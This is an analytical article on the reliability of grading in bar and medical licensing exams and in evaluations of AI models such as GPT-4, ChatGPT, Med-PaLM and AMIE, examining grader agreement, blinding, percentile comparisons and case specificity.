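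Two graders score each written answer independently, without seeing the candidate's name or each other's score. If the scores differ by more than a set tolerance, the answer goes to adjudication. *Building a Better Process* (Light and Shoemaker, 2025) describes adjudication either by a team leader who reviews the answer or by the graders, who discuss it until they agree. Every answer gets a second reading before anyone knows who has passed, which avoids the bias of regrading only failures.

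NCBE tested the system in January 2026 with about 1,500 people who had already taken the old bar exam. NCBE (2026) compares the results with those of a prototype exam in October 2024. The percentages below are the share of answers for which the two graders' scores matched or fell within the tolerance.

| Type of written task | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance tasks | 95% | 77% |
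| Legal research, short answers | 82% | 88% |
| Legal research, one-issue task | 88% | 92% |
| Client counselling questions | 75% | 78% |
| Drafting questions | 93% | 97% |

NCBE describes agreement as strong and consistent with the prototype, but on performance tasks, which carry 30% of the total score, the share of answers needing adjudication rose from 5.5% to 22.7%. Agreement improved on other question types, but this may be partly because graders had less to judge. Candidates had little at stake, and their median time on drafting questions fell from 18 minutes to 4. Across all five question types, the share needing adjudication hardly changed, from 20% to 19%.

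Sources differ on how much the adjudication rate fell earlier. McWilliams (2025) reports a drop of 14 points, from 39% in a first field test to 25% in the prototype. NCBE's later report gives about 30% for the field test, and its counts for the prototype work out to 20%, a drop of about 10 points.

In the January trial, using a second grader helped reviewers catch a grader whose standards didn't match the rubric. Agreement on four counselling questions was only 47% to 56%. Reviewers noticed the pattern in the adjudication data and corrected the scores. Teams that met several times during grading also needed much less adjudication than teams that never met or met only at the end.

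Reliability for the whole exam, including multiple choice, was 0.87 in the trial, down from 0.90 in the prototype. The standard error was about 11.5 points on a scale from 500 to 750. A candidate with a true score of 615, the middle of NCBE's recommended range for the pass mark, would score below 603 or above 627 about one time in three.

The first live sitting followed in July 2026, and 2,640 candidates finished it, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, reported that Washington had to cancel its July sitting because of hardware and configuration problems, and that 171 candidates took a makeup exam in September. Before the launch, The Bar Examiner (2026) set out a plan to compare agreement and adjudication rates in live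 sittings with those from the trials. The scores won't reveal much about grading, because candidates receive a single composite and, according to The Bar Examiner, no separate score for written work. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* also warns against comparing NextGen scores with scores on the old scale.

### Why medicine gave up essays

Medical examiners faced the same problems earlier and largely abandoned essays. The National Board of Medical Examiners, whose exams many US states accepted for licensing, replaced its essays with multiple-choice questions in the early 1950s. Machines could score the answers, which eliminated disagreement between graders. Candidates could also answer dozens of questions in the time an essay took, so an exam could cover far more of medicine.

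The board held an oral exam at the bedside until the 1960s. A candidate examined a real patient and then answered an examiner's questions. The result depended heavily on which patient and examiner the candidate got.

Better-designed clinical exams are much more reliable, given enough testing time. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates rotate through short stations, often with actors as patients, while examiners score them on checklists or rating scales. Each candidate faces many cases and many examiners, so one unlucky case or examiner affects the result less. Reliability rises with the number of stations, just as it does with the number of questions in a written exam. A clinical exam with only a few stations can be unreliable even if its examiners agree closely.

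### More cases or more graders?

The main reason is case specificity, the finding that how well a doctor handles one case predicts little about how well the same doctor will handle the next. Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka drew attention to it in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), after watching physicians work through simulated cases. They had hoped to identify a general skill in diagnosis, but performance varied greatly from case to case, apparently because it depended on what each physician knew about that problem. Later studies have typically found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3 between scores on different cases. The 0.25 implied by the bar exam's written scores is in that range.

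A second grader can't do anything about case specificity. Let $A$ be the variance in scores due to candidates' general ability, $C$ the variance due to how well a candidate happens to suit a case, and $G$ the variance due to grading error. With $n$ cases and $m$ different graders for each one, reliability is:

$$R = \frac{A}{A + \dfrac{C}{n} + \dfrac{G}{nm}}$$

Using more cases reduces both the error from the choice of case and the error from the grader, while using more graders per case reduces only the grader error. Suppose ability accounts for 25% of the variance in single scores, the case for 50% and the grader for 25%. These figures are invented, but they give a respectable correlation of 0.75 between two graders of the same answer, and they reproduce the bar exam's reliability of 0.73 for eight pieces of writing.

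| Design | Readings per candidate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases, one grader each | 8 | 0.73 |
| 8 cases, two graders each | 16 | 0.76 |
| 16 cases, one grader each | 16 | 0.84 |
| 8 cases, graded without any error | – | 0.80 |

For the same amount of reading, doubling the cases improves reliability more than doubling the graders, and even more than grading the original eight cases perfectly. The size of the advantage depends on how much scores vary with the cases and how much with the graders. If graders disagreed about nearly everything and the cases hardly mattered, the two options would be almost equal. New cases also take time to write and answer, so a second grader may still be the more practical choice for an exam board.

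A score based on one bar exam sitting's six essays and two performance tests depends heavily on which eight questions came up. Physicians' ratings of a chatbot on a handful of cases likewise depend heavily on which cases were chosen. It is easy to have a model answer more questions, which would reduce this dependence, but extra cases won't correct for a panel that is uniformly too harsh or too generous.

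## Did GPT-4 earn its bar exam score?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Four researchers with early access to GPT-4, two of them from the legal AI company Casetext, had run the exam. Their paper, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues), reported a score of 297 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, for which states set passing scores between 260 and 273. OpenAI gave the score as 298, which Katz and colleagues say GPT-4 would reach with the best prompt.

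GPT-4's reported bar exam pass and top 10% ranking both depend on how the researchers graded its writing, but the ranking also depends on which human candidates they compared it with.

### How the researchers graded the writing

Katz and colleagues used the six essays and two performance tests from the July 2022 bar exam. OpenAI checked these questions against GPT-4's training data and found no overlap. The researchers gave the model each part of a question separately, with light rewording, because it wrote more detailed answers that way. Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney, scored the answers on the usual six-point scale. As references, they used "representative good" answers written by real candidates and released by state bars.

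GPT-4's essay grades ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence. It lost the most credit on three parts, where it miscalculated how to divide the assets of an invalid trust, answered a question about federal jurisdiction incorrectly, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find very hard.

As a check, the authors gave "blinded samples" of the answers to peers, whose assessments "met or exceeded" the authors' own. This is some evidence that the two authors weren't unusually generous. But they don't report how many peers took part, how many answers each one read or what scores the peers gave. The peers may also have been just as lenient as the authors.

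The check looks weaker in the final version of the paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) write that the peers saw "selected samples", and they no longer describe the peers as working independently. They also write that the two authors agreed on each score through debate. Debate can catch mistakes, but it leaves only one score per answer, so nobody can calculate how closely the two graders agreed.

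### From 4.2 to 297

A simple proportional calculation gives the same points that Katz and colleagues reported for the written parts. The table also includes ChatGPT, the older model they tested for comparison.

| Part of the exam | GPT-4's result | GPT-4's points | ChatGPT's result | ChatGPT's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (200 points) | 75.7% correct | 157 | 49.2% correct | 116 |
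| Essays (120 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 | 3.0 out of 6 | 3.0/6 × 120 = 60 |
| Performance tests (80 points) | 4.2 out of 6 | 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 | 2.8 out of 6 | 2.8/6 × 80 = 37 |
| Total | | 297 | | 213 |

GPT-4's written total was therefore 140 out of 200. The model's two performance grades, 4.2 and 4.1, average 4.15. Without rounding, that average would have earned 55 points instead of 56.

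Bar examiners instead rank candidates' answers against one another and then scale the totals to the same candidates' multiple-choice results, so a 4.2 has no fixed value. For example, in two invented states, multiple-choice scores average 140 with a standard deviation of 15. In the first, graders use the whole scale, and candidates' average written grades have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0, so a 4.2 becomes a scaled score of about 150. In the second, graders bunch their grades near the top, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 4.2 becomes 131. GPT-4's total would be about 307 in the first state and 288 in the second.

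Proportional conversion could therefore have made GPT-4's score too low or too high, but it is probably not far off for a grade of 4.2. Katz and colleagues note that graders generally consider a 4 a passing grade. Converted proportionally, a 4 on every written answer is worth 133 points. Doubling that to cover both halves of the exam gives 267, which is in the middle of the range of pass lines. The more serious doubt is whether GPT-4's answers deserved a 4.2.

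### Three objections to the grading

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the best-known critique, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He raised three objections to the essay grading.

His first criticism was that Katz and colleagues reported using no rubric. Bar graders work from NCBE's grading materials, while the two authors had only the "good" answers. Maryland's examiners, who released these answers, say they are neither average nor necessarily perfect, and don't publish their grades. An answer as good as one of these could be worth a 4, a 5 or a 6. Katz and colleagues anticipated this kind of criticism, writing that the good answers and the extra reviewers made it less likely that an error would be big enough to change their conclusion. That is reasonable if the conclusion is only that GPT-4 passed, because the good answers show what successful work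 looks like. But they are little help in telling a 4 from a 5.

Martínez also objected that the two graders reported no training in bar exam grading. They were experts in law, but someone can know the law without knowing how much credit examiners give for spotting an issue and then analysing it badly.

His remaining objection was to the lack of blinding and calibration. The two authors knew they were grading a machine, and a later section covers the experiments on how much that matters. They also didn't calibrate their grading on a shared set of papers of varying quality, as bar graders do.

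Martínez compares the study with bar grading at its best, and some human candidates' essays are also graded less carefully than he describes. But even a poorly trained bar grader reads many candidates' answers to the same question, including weak and middling ones. Katz and colleagues had only successful human answers for comparison. A rubric would have helped them, but it couldn't have shown where GPT-4's answers would rank among those of real candidates.

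In the final version of their paper, which cites Martínez's critique, Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't replicate NCBE's grading process. They say they tried to score somewhat conservatively, and they invite readers to judge the answers for themselves. They had put all of GPT-4's written answers online, so another team could regrade them alongside candidates' essays. Martínez gave good reasons to doubt the written score of 140, but he didn't regrade the answers and gave no evidence of what the right score would be.

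He did point to some indirect evidence. OpenAI reported much lower percentiles for GPT-4 on three other exams that involve writing. GPT-4 scored at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and between the 8th and the 44th on two Advanced Placement English exams for high school students. It did no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on any of the three. These results look odd beside a bar exam score in the top 10%, but less odd beside the written score alone, because 140 is only average among July test takers.

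### Why the percentile fell

Martínez could check the multiple-choice half of the exam properly because it has an answer key. He ran GPT-4 through the questions 50 times, and it averaged 75.6% correct, compared with the original 75.7%. Changing the prompt made more difference than repeating the test. Accuracy fell to 70.9% (about 150 scaled points) when the prompt simply asked GPT-4 to answer the question, and rose to 79.5% (about 164) when the prompt included worked examples.

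The top-10% claim was much harder to trace. OpenAI's technical report cites "official score distributions" for its percentiles, but NCBE doesn't publish any for this exam. Katz and colleagues mentioned a percentile only in a footnote to the first version of their paper, where they used a chart "from a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the chart was for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam.

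February is an unusually easy month in which to rank highly, because many of the candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. The median score, converted to the 400-point scale, was about 264 in February 2019 and about 282 in July. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score and compared it with four different groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Writing |
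|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's rank dropped from the 90th percentile to the 68th, or to the 62nd, because its score was compared with those of different groups of test-takers, not because its answers were regraded. The score itself is the same in every row. News reports that GPT-4 had done worse than OpenAI claimed were right about its rank, but Martínez did not find that it answered any question worse than Katz and colleagues reported.

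The last two rows are also less certain than the first two, because no percentile charts exist for first-time candidates or for those who passed. Martínez instead assumed that their scores follow a bell curve and estimated its average and spread from published means, score distributions and pass rates. Among candidates who passed, he places GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile in his abstract but at the 45th in his results section and tables. He says in a footnote that he estimated the spread differently in an earlier version of the paper, so the 48 may be left over from that version.

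The 15th percentile for writing is probably a little too low. Martínez estimated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as though they had all failed. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because some weak writers pass on the strength of their multiple-choice scores. If scores on the two halves correlate at 0.66, the average Albanese reported for July 2015, GPT-4's writing would be at about the 20th percentile among those who passed.

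Katz and Bommarito rejected the new ranking. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was conservative, partly because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and partly because they had compared it with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set later law students back. The first reason concerns GPT-4's score and doesn't make February's candidates any more typical. The second would require an implausibly large decline. On the July chart that Martínez used, the 90th percentile is a score of 320, so July's candidates would have to score about 22 points lower for GPT-4's 298 to reach it. For comparison, TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* reports that the national multiple-choice average fell by 1.7 points between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 3.4 points on the whole exam with the writing scaled to match.

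The right comparison group depends on the claim. For a claim about "test takers", July's candidates are a reasonable choice because they include both first-timers and repeaters, but aren't mostly repeaters. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez argued that it is fairer to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with candidates who passed if the claim is about lawyers. In his table, GPT-4 ranks near the top 10% only against February's candidates.

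### How wrong could the essay grades be?

Errors in the essay grades are much more likely to change GPT-4's rank than whether it passed. With 157 points from multiple choice, it needed 113 from the written half to reach 270, the most common passing score. It got 140, 27 more than it needed. The table shows what lower written scores would have meant, using proportional conversion and Martínez's estimates for first-time candidates.

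| Written score | Average grade | Total score | Percentile, writing | Percentile, whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 (reported) | 4.2 | 297 | 42nd | 62nd |
| 131 | 3.9 | 288 | 24th | about 51st |
| 113 | 3.4 | 270 | about 4th | 31st |

A different panel would have had to grade GPT-4's writing about 0.8 of a point lower on average, on a six-point scale, to fail it. That is a large difference, and Martínez agrees that the scores would have to be wildly wrong to overturn the pass. But the pass is weak evidence of writing ability. As the bottom row shows, GPT-4's multiple-choice score was so strong that it could have passed with worse essays than about 96% of first-time candidates.

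In the middle row, the written score is only nine points lower, which is about a quarter of a point in the average grade. Martínez calculates that losing those nine points would move GPT-4's writing from the 48th percentile to the 31st among all July candidates. A panel could easily be a quarter of a point too generous without anyone noticing. Random error could also be that large. If each of the eight grades were typically off by three-quarters of a point, in either direction, their average would typically be off by about a quarter. Even perfect grading wouldn't have made GPT-4's rank precise, because the rank depends so much on which eight questions come up.

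### Blind grading in law schools

Law professors have run a better test by grading a model's exam answers together with their students'. Choi, Hickman and colleagues (2023) were the first to do so, in *ChatGPT Goes to Law School*. One of the four authors had ChatGPT answer final exams from four courses at the University of Minnesota and formatted its answers to look like a student's. The other three graded the essays without knowing which exam was ChatGPT's, then recalculated the students' grades leaving out ChatGPT's exams.

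ChatGPT averaged a C+, enough to pass all four courses, though it came at or near the bottom of each class:

| Course | Grade | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Law | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee Benefits | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation (multiple choice only) | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | C− | 75th of 75 |

Because the professors graded on a curve, how harshly they graded affected ChatGPT and the students alike. The blinding may not have been perfect. The graders knew that a machine had written one of the exams, and ChatGPT's essays had no typos or grammatical errors, which Choi and colleagues call perhaps suspicious for a timed exam.

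Their results also provide a rough check on the bar exam study. On average, ChatGPT's answers to the 12 essay questions were at the 17th percentile of the Minnesota students. Those students were a strong group, and 99% of their predecessors in 2022 had passed the bar at the first attempt. In the bar exam study, ChatGPT's written score was 97 out of 200, which Martínez's estimates put below the 1st percentile of first-time candidates. The exams and the students were different, but it would be surprising if ChatGPT wrote better essays than about one in six Minnesota students and almost nobody taking the bar. Either Katz and colleagues graded ChatGPT harshly or, more likely, proportional conversion exaggerates the gap between a 3 and a 4. That conversion makes one grade worth 33 scaled points, compared with 15 in the invented state whose graders use the whole scale.

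If so, some of GPT-4's apparent gain over ChatGPT in exam points came from the conversion. The claim that GPT-4 improved on ChatGPT is better supported, because the same two people graded both models.

Evidence from law schools is consistent with GPT-4 writing average or below-average essays. Martínez cites a 2023 study at the University of Maryland in which GPT-4's grades in five courses ranged from C− to B. In an experiment summarised in TaxProf Blog's *AI Assistance In Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz gave some students access to GPT-4 during law exams. GPT-4 significantly improved their scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays.

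Later models have done far better. Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues at Maryland had OpenAI's o3 take eight final exams in spring 2025 and graded it on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo would have earned grades ranging from B+ to D. Two of o3's weaker grades were due to missing information rather than poor legal reasoning. In one course the researchers forgot to give it a key part of the instructions, and in another it didn't know about a recent Supreme Court decision that had overturned an important precedent.

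The 2025 grading was not truly blind. For the following semester, the researchers planned to have the registrar paste the model's answers into the normal exam software, and to tell the model to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes. The professors could then also test whether they could pick out the machine's answers.

In spring 2026 Blair-Stanek and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model. It earned two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The researchers found no noticeable improvement on o3 and thought GPT-5.5 had arguably done worse. GPT-5.5's simple average is slightly higher, but the two models are about level if o3's two explained grades are left out. The researchers acknowledge that with only eight exams for each model, a small difference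 could easily be chance. A curve that stops at A+ also can't show much improvement in a model that was already earning A+s.

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026) reports a comparison that avoids both the curve and its ceiling. Sixteen US law professors wrote 40 questions like those students ask in contracts courses, and short answers to them. They then compared 2,918 anonymised pairs of human and AI answers, and preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. The models did about as well as the best professors. The professors also flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12% of the human ones as potentially misleading or harmful, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*.

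The 2,918 judgements aren't independent, because they all come from the same 40 questions and 16 people. The task also involved short tutoring answers in one subject, which are very different from a 90-minute performance test.

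## Do claims that models pass medical exams survive regrading?

A month before OpenAI announced GPT-4's bar exam score, ChatGPT was in the news for nearly passing the US medical licensing exam. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) reported that the model performed at or near the passing threshold, roughly 60%, on all three parts of the exam. Medical students take Step 1, on basic science, and Step 2CK, on clinical knowledge, while physicians in training take Step 3.

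The exam questions are multiple choice, so Kung and colleagues made an open-ended version. They took 376 official sample questions from June 2022 and removed those with images, leaving 350. They deleted the answer options and added a prompt, such as a request for the patient's diagnosis. They also gave ChatGPT the original multiple-choice questions, with and without an instruction to justify its choice. They entered each question in a new chat.

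Two physicians scored every response for accuracy, concordance (whether the explanation fitted the answer) and insight (whether it contained a valid point that would be new and not obvious to a student at that stage). They trained together on 20 questions and otherwise worked without seeing each other's scores. To limit halo effects, they scored all the responses for accuracy, then all for concordance, then all for insight. A third physician settled 21 items they couldn't agree on.

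The physicians agreed well, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.81 for open-ended answers and above 0.9 for multiple choice. But their job was easier than grading essays, because each question had one correct option and judging accuracy mainly meant deciding whether ChatGPT's text matched it.

### The indeterminate answers

The physicians could also call an answer "indeterminate", a verdict that the main text of the paper doesn't define. Kung and colleagues reported every score twice, with these answers dropped and with them counted in the total. Their percentages for the open-ended version imply these numbers of answers:

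| Part | Accurate | Inaccurate | Indeterminate | Score if dropped | Score if counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 54 | 18 | 47 | 75.0% | 45.4% |
| Step 2CK | 59 | 37 | 13 | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Step 3 | 75 | 34 | 13 | 68.8% | 61.5% |

(The paper lists 102 questions for Step 2CK, but only 109 fits both its percentages and its total of 350.)

ChatGPT scores above 60% on all three parts if indeterminate answers are excluded, but only on Step 3 if they are included. This choice changes the Step 1 score by 30 percentage points. By comparison, the third physician decided 21 items, about 6% of the questions, so reversing all those decisions would have changed the overall score by at most about six points.

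A human candidate can't have difficult questions removed from the total, so keeping the indeterminate answers in the total is the fairer comparison. This is slightly harsh on ChatGPT, because a candidate who is unsure can guess. If ChatGPT had guessed among five options on the 47 indeterminate Step 1 questions, it would have gained about nine correct answers and scored 53%. Kung and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT scored above 50% on all the exams, which is true only if the indeterminate answers are dropped.

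ChatGPT scored lower still on the original multiple-choice questions. Across all three parts, it got about 49% right with indeterminate answers counted, compared with 54% on the open-ended version. Without indeterminate answers, the scores were 59% and 68%. This is odd because answer options normally make a question easier. The two physicians may have given credit for free-text answers that were close to the right option without clearly choosing it. If both were generous in this way, their kappa would still be high. ChatGPT may also have handled the two formats differently, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the scores alone.

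### Repeats with new questions and new models

A later study can get a different result because it uses different graders, different questions or a newer model. To isolate the effect of the graders, a new panel would have to grade the same answers. Nobody appears to have done this with ChatGPT's answers, although Kung and colleagues published them. *Analyzing Question Characteristics Influencing ChatGPT's Performance in 3000 USMLE®-Style Questions* describes larger studies as substantiating their result. But those studies used new questions, so they can't show whether the two physicians graded the original answers too generously.

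The choice of questions can greatly affect a model's score. Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, tested ChatGPT on four sets of multiple-choice questions. On Step 1 questions, it scored 44% on a set from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank, and 64.4% on free official samples. On Step 2 questions, the scores were 42% and 57.8%. Graders' judgment can't explain these gaps of about 20 and 16 points, because multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

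The dispute over 60% soon mattered less because of newer models. In *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 56.9% of 1,840 Step 3 practice questions correctly, while ChatGPT 4 answered 84.7% of 229 correctly. The question sets differed, but a 28-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

*Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, a study from September 2026, again used free-text answers, this time from much newer models. Two experts graded answers to 100 cases without knowing which model had written each one. The experts' grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.89, and their kappa for whether an answer contained an unsafe recommendation was 0.78.

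| Study and model | Exam or cases | Graders | Blinding | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung and colleagues: ChatGPT | 350 licensing exam questions, open-ended | 2 physicians, with a third for 21 items | From each other | Kappa 0.74–0.81 | 54% correct, or 68% with indeterminate answers dropped |
| Gilson and colleagues: ChatGPT | Four sets for Steps 1 and 2, multiple choice | Answer key | – | – | 42% to 64% correct |
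| *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?*: ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 | Step 3 practice questions, multiple choice | Answer key | – | – | 57% and 85% correct |
| *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*: ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 laboratory medicine cases, open-ended | 2 experts | From the model's identity | Intraclass correlation 0.89 | 22.5, 21.1 and 20.6 out of 24 |

ChatGPT led Gemini by 1.4 points in the laboratory study, and random disagreement between the two experts can't explain that gap. With an intraclass correlation of 0.89 and scores that vary by about 2.5 points, the grading error is around 0.8 points per answer, or less than 0.1 when averaged over 100 cases. The lead could still reflect a shared preference for ChatGPT's style.

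### Physicians' ratings of Med-PaLM

Much medical advice can't be checked against an answer key the way multiple-choice exam answers can. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Google's Med-PaLM model and a method for grading long answers to questions from the public, such as how serious atrial fibrillation is. Clinicians judged each answer on 12 criteria, including agreement with scientific consensus, likelihood of harm, missing content and possible bias. Five people without medical training also rated how helpful the answers were.

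To calibrate the grading, three clinicians each rated 25 answers from each set of questions, and the researchers revised the instructions over several rounds until the clinicians' ratings converged. In the main evaluation, however, only one of nine clinicians rated each answer. Agreement among the three doesn't guarantee that the nine would agree as well, and agreement among the nine can't be measured from one rating per answer.

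Suppose the percentage of answers that clinicians call harmless varies from one clinician to another, with a standard deviation of nine percentage points. If nine clinicians each rate an equal share of the answers, the overall percentage will typically be about three points away from what clinicians in general would give, however many answers they rate.

Direct comparisons are less exposed to this error. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023), physicians rated the answers that Med-PaLM, its successor Med-PaLM 2 and other physicians gave to 140 questions. In side-by-side comparisons, the raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those written by physicians on several axes, including factuality, reasoning and likelihood of harm. Med-PaLM 2's answers were also longer on average, and a later section covers how much length alone raises ratings.

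### AMIE against primary care doctors

Google's *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) compared AMIE, a chat system trained to interview and diagnose patients, with 20 primary care doctors. Both carried out whole consultations with actors playing the patients, in a format adapted from the objective structured clinical examination.

Each actor had two text chats of up to 20 minutes about the same case, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order. The researchers didn't tell the actors which was which and instructed both AMIE and the doctors not to reveal whether they were human. After each chat, the actor rated the conversation, and AMIE or the doctor submitted a ranked list of three to ten possible diagnoses and a plan for the patient. Specialists in the relevant field then graded both consultations, in random order and without being told who had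 conducted them. The specialists had the correct diagnosis, a list of acceptable alternatives and notes on what a good consultation should cover.

The final version appeared in *Nature* more than a year later, as Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*. By then the grading had changed considerably:

| | Preprint, January 2024 | *Nature*, April 2025 |
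|---|---|---|
| Cases | 149 | 159 |
| Specialist graders | 23 | 33 |
| Specialists per case | 1 | 3 |
| AMIE significantly ahead, specialists' ratings | 28 of 32 axes | 30 of 32 axes |
| AMIE significantly ahead, actors' ratings | 24 of 26 axes | 25 of 26 axes |

The journal's *Peer Review File* explains the change. One referee complained that the manuscript gave no information about the number of specialists, their training or their reliability, and called this "a major weakness for all expert rater outcomes". The researchers replied that they had used one specialist per case but had since collected enough ratings to have three.

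This is the closest thing to a true regrading among these studies, and AMIE kept its lead. The ten extra cases, in which patients had no new disease of concern, complicate the comparison of the axis counts, but Tu and colleagues report that AMIE was also more accurate than the doctors on the other 149 cases. The new panel wasn't entirely independent, because one of its three ratings was apparently the original specialist's.

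The rise from 28 to 30 axes could have happened even if the new specialists thought no more highly of AMIE, because taking the median of three ratings reduces random error and makes a difference of the same size easier to detect. The 32 axes also aren't separate tests, since a halo effect could have raised many scores at once.

### A model as the second grader

Tu and colleagues also had a model, Med-PaLM 2, judge whether each diagnosis matched the correct one. In the preprint, AMIE's lead was significant when specialists graded, whether only the first diagnosis on each list counted or all ten did. With Med-PaLM 2 as the grader, the lead was significant only when at least the top three diagnoses counted, or at least the top five if acceptable alternatives were also counted as correct.

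Specialists accepted closely related diagnoses, while Med-PaLM 2 had to decide whether a diagnosis was correct. This difference in standards probably doesn't fully explain their different results, because specialists also put AMIE significantly ahead when only exact matches counted. In the peer review file, the researchers report a kappa of 0.555 for agreement between Med-PaLM 2 and the median specialist. AMIE's overall advantage in diagnosis is therefore better supported than its advantage on the single most likely diagnosis.

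The preprint's results also varied by location, with AMIE's diagnostic lead significant in the 67 cases run in Canada but not in the 82 run in India. To find out why, Tu and colleagues repeated 40 cases in the other country and had Med-PaLM 2 grade them. The results were similar in both places, so they concluded that differences between actors or graders were unlikely to be the cause. The repeat is good evidence about the actors but provides little evidence about the specialist graders, because none of them graded the repeated consultations.

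### What the specialists agreed on

The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* reports high agreement among the three specialists. Kappa ranged from 0.51 for asking about medication to 0.91 for explaining information comprehensively, and it was above 0.6 on 31 of the 32 axes. These figures are for a narrow question, however, which was whether each specialist rated AMIE at least as highly as the doctor. They also use Randolph's kappa, which always sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts:

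$$\kappa_R = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{0.5}$$

A Randolph's kappa of 0.91 means that two specialists gave the same verdict about 95% of the time. But two graders who ignored the consultations and each picked "at least as good" at random 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases. Their Randolph's kappa would be 0.81, while their Cohen's kappa would be zero.

Tu and colleagues chose Randolph's version because few verdicts went against AMIE, which can make ordinary kappa misleadingly low. The high values are good evidence that specialists rarely rated AMIE below the doctor, but much weaker evidence that they agreed AMIE was better, because a tie and a win for AMIE count as the same verdict. The values also don't show whether specialists agreed on how good either consultation was.

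Comparing AMIE with doctors largely cancels out how harshly the specialists grade, but not any preference they have for AMIE's style. AMIE wrote much longer and more structured messages than the doctors, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this style limited the blinding. Peter Szolovits, one of the referees, thought they had missed an opportunity by not asking the actors to guess whether they were talking to a doctor or to AMIE. The guesses would have shown how well the blinding worked, at least for the actors.

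Another referee objected to using specialists as graders. Specialists mostly see patients who are ill, while much of a primary care doctor's work is ruling out disease, so specialists might value a long list of possible diagnoses more than a family doctor would. AMIE gave ten, and the doctors gave about five on average. The researchers answered that specialists would be the strictest judges and had applied the same standard to both sides. But the same standard would still favor AMIE if it rewarded longer lists. The ten cases without new disease were too few to settle the matter, although AMIE seemed to do better on those too.

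The study's use of 159 cases is a strength because performance varies so much from case to case. The evidence on the doctors is weaker because each handled only about eight cases, over an unfamiliar text chat, after two practice sessions.

### Free-text claims since 2025

Google has kept using people as the main graders of AMIE. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors sent images such as skin photographs and heart tracings while chatting with AMIE and with primary care doctors. The actors and specialists then rated both. The researchers added a rubric for how well each used the images.

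*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a version of AMIE that works under a physician's supervision. It compared the system with primary care doctors who had less than five years' experience, and with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers combined human ratings with model graders, which they describe as AI self-evaluation. The human ratings are the more important evidence, because a model grader related to the system it grades may share its blind spots. OpenAI's HealthBench, covered in the next section, relies much more heavily on model graders.

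*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, published in June 2026, moved from diagnosis to treatment over several visits. Specialists and actors assessed AMIE and 21 primary care doctors on 100 cases in a blinded study. A separate test of medication knowledge used multiple-choice questions, so it didn't depend on graders' judgement.

Blinding became harder when AMIE moved to video. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), clinical evaluators assessed 100 cases, each handled by AMIE in text, by AMIE on a video call, and by a doctor on a video call. The researchers call the study "partially blinded". The actors playing patients can presumably tell a doctor on video from an AI system, so their expectations could affect both their ratings and their acting.

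## Does a detailed rubric make experts agree?

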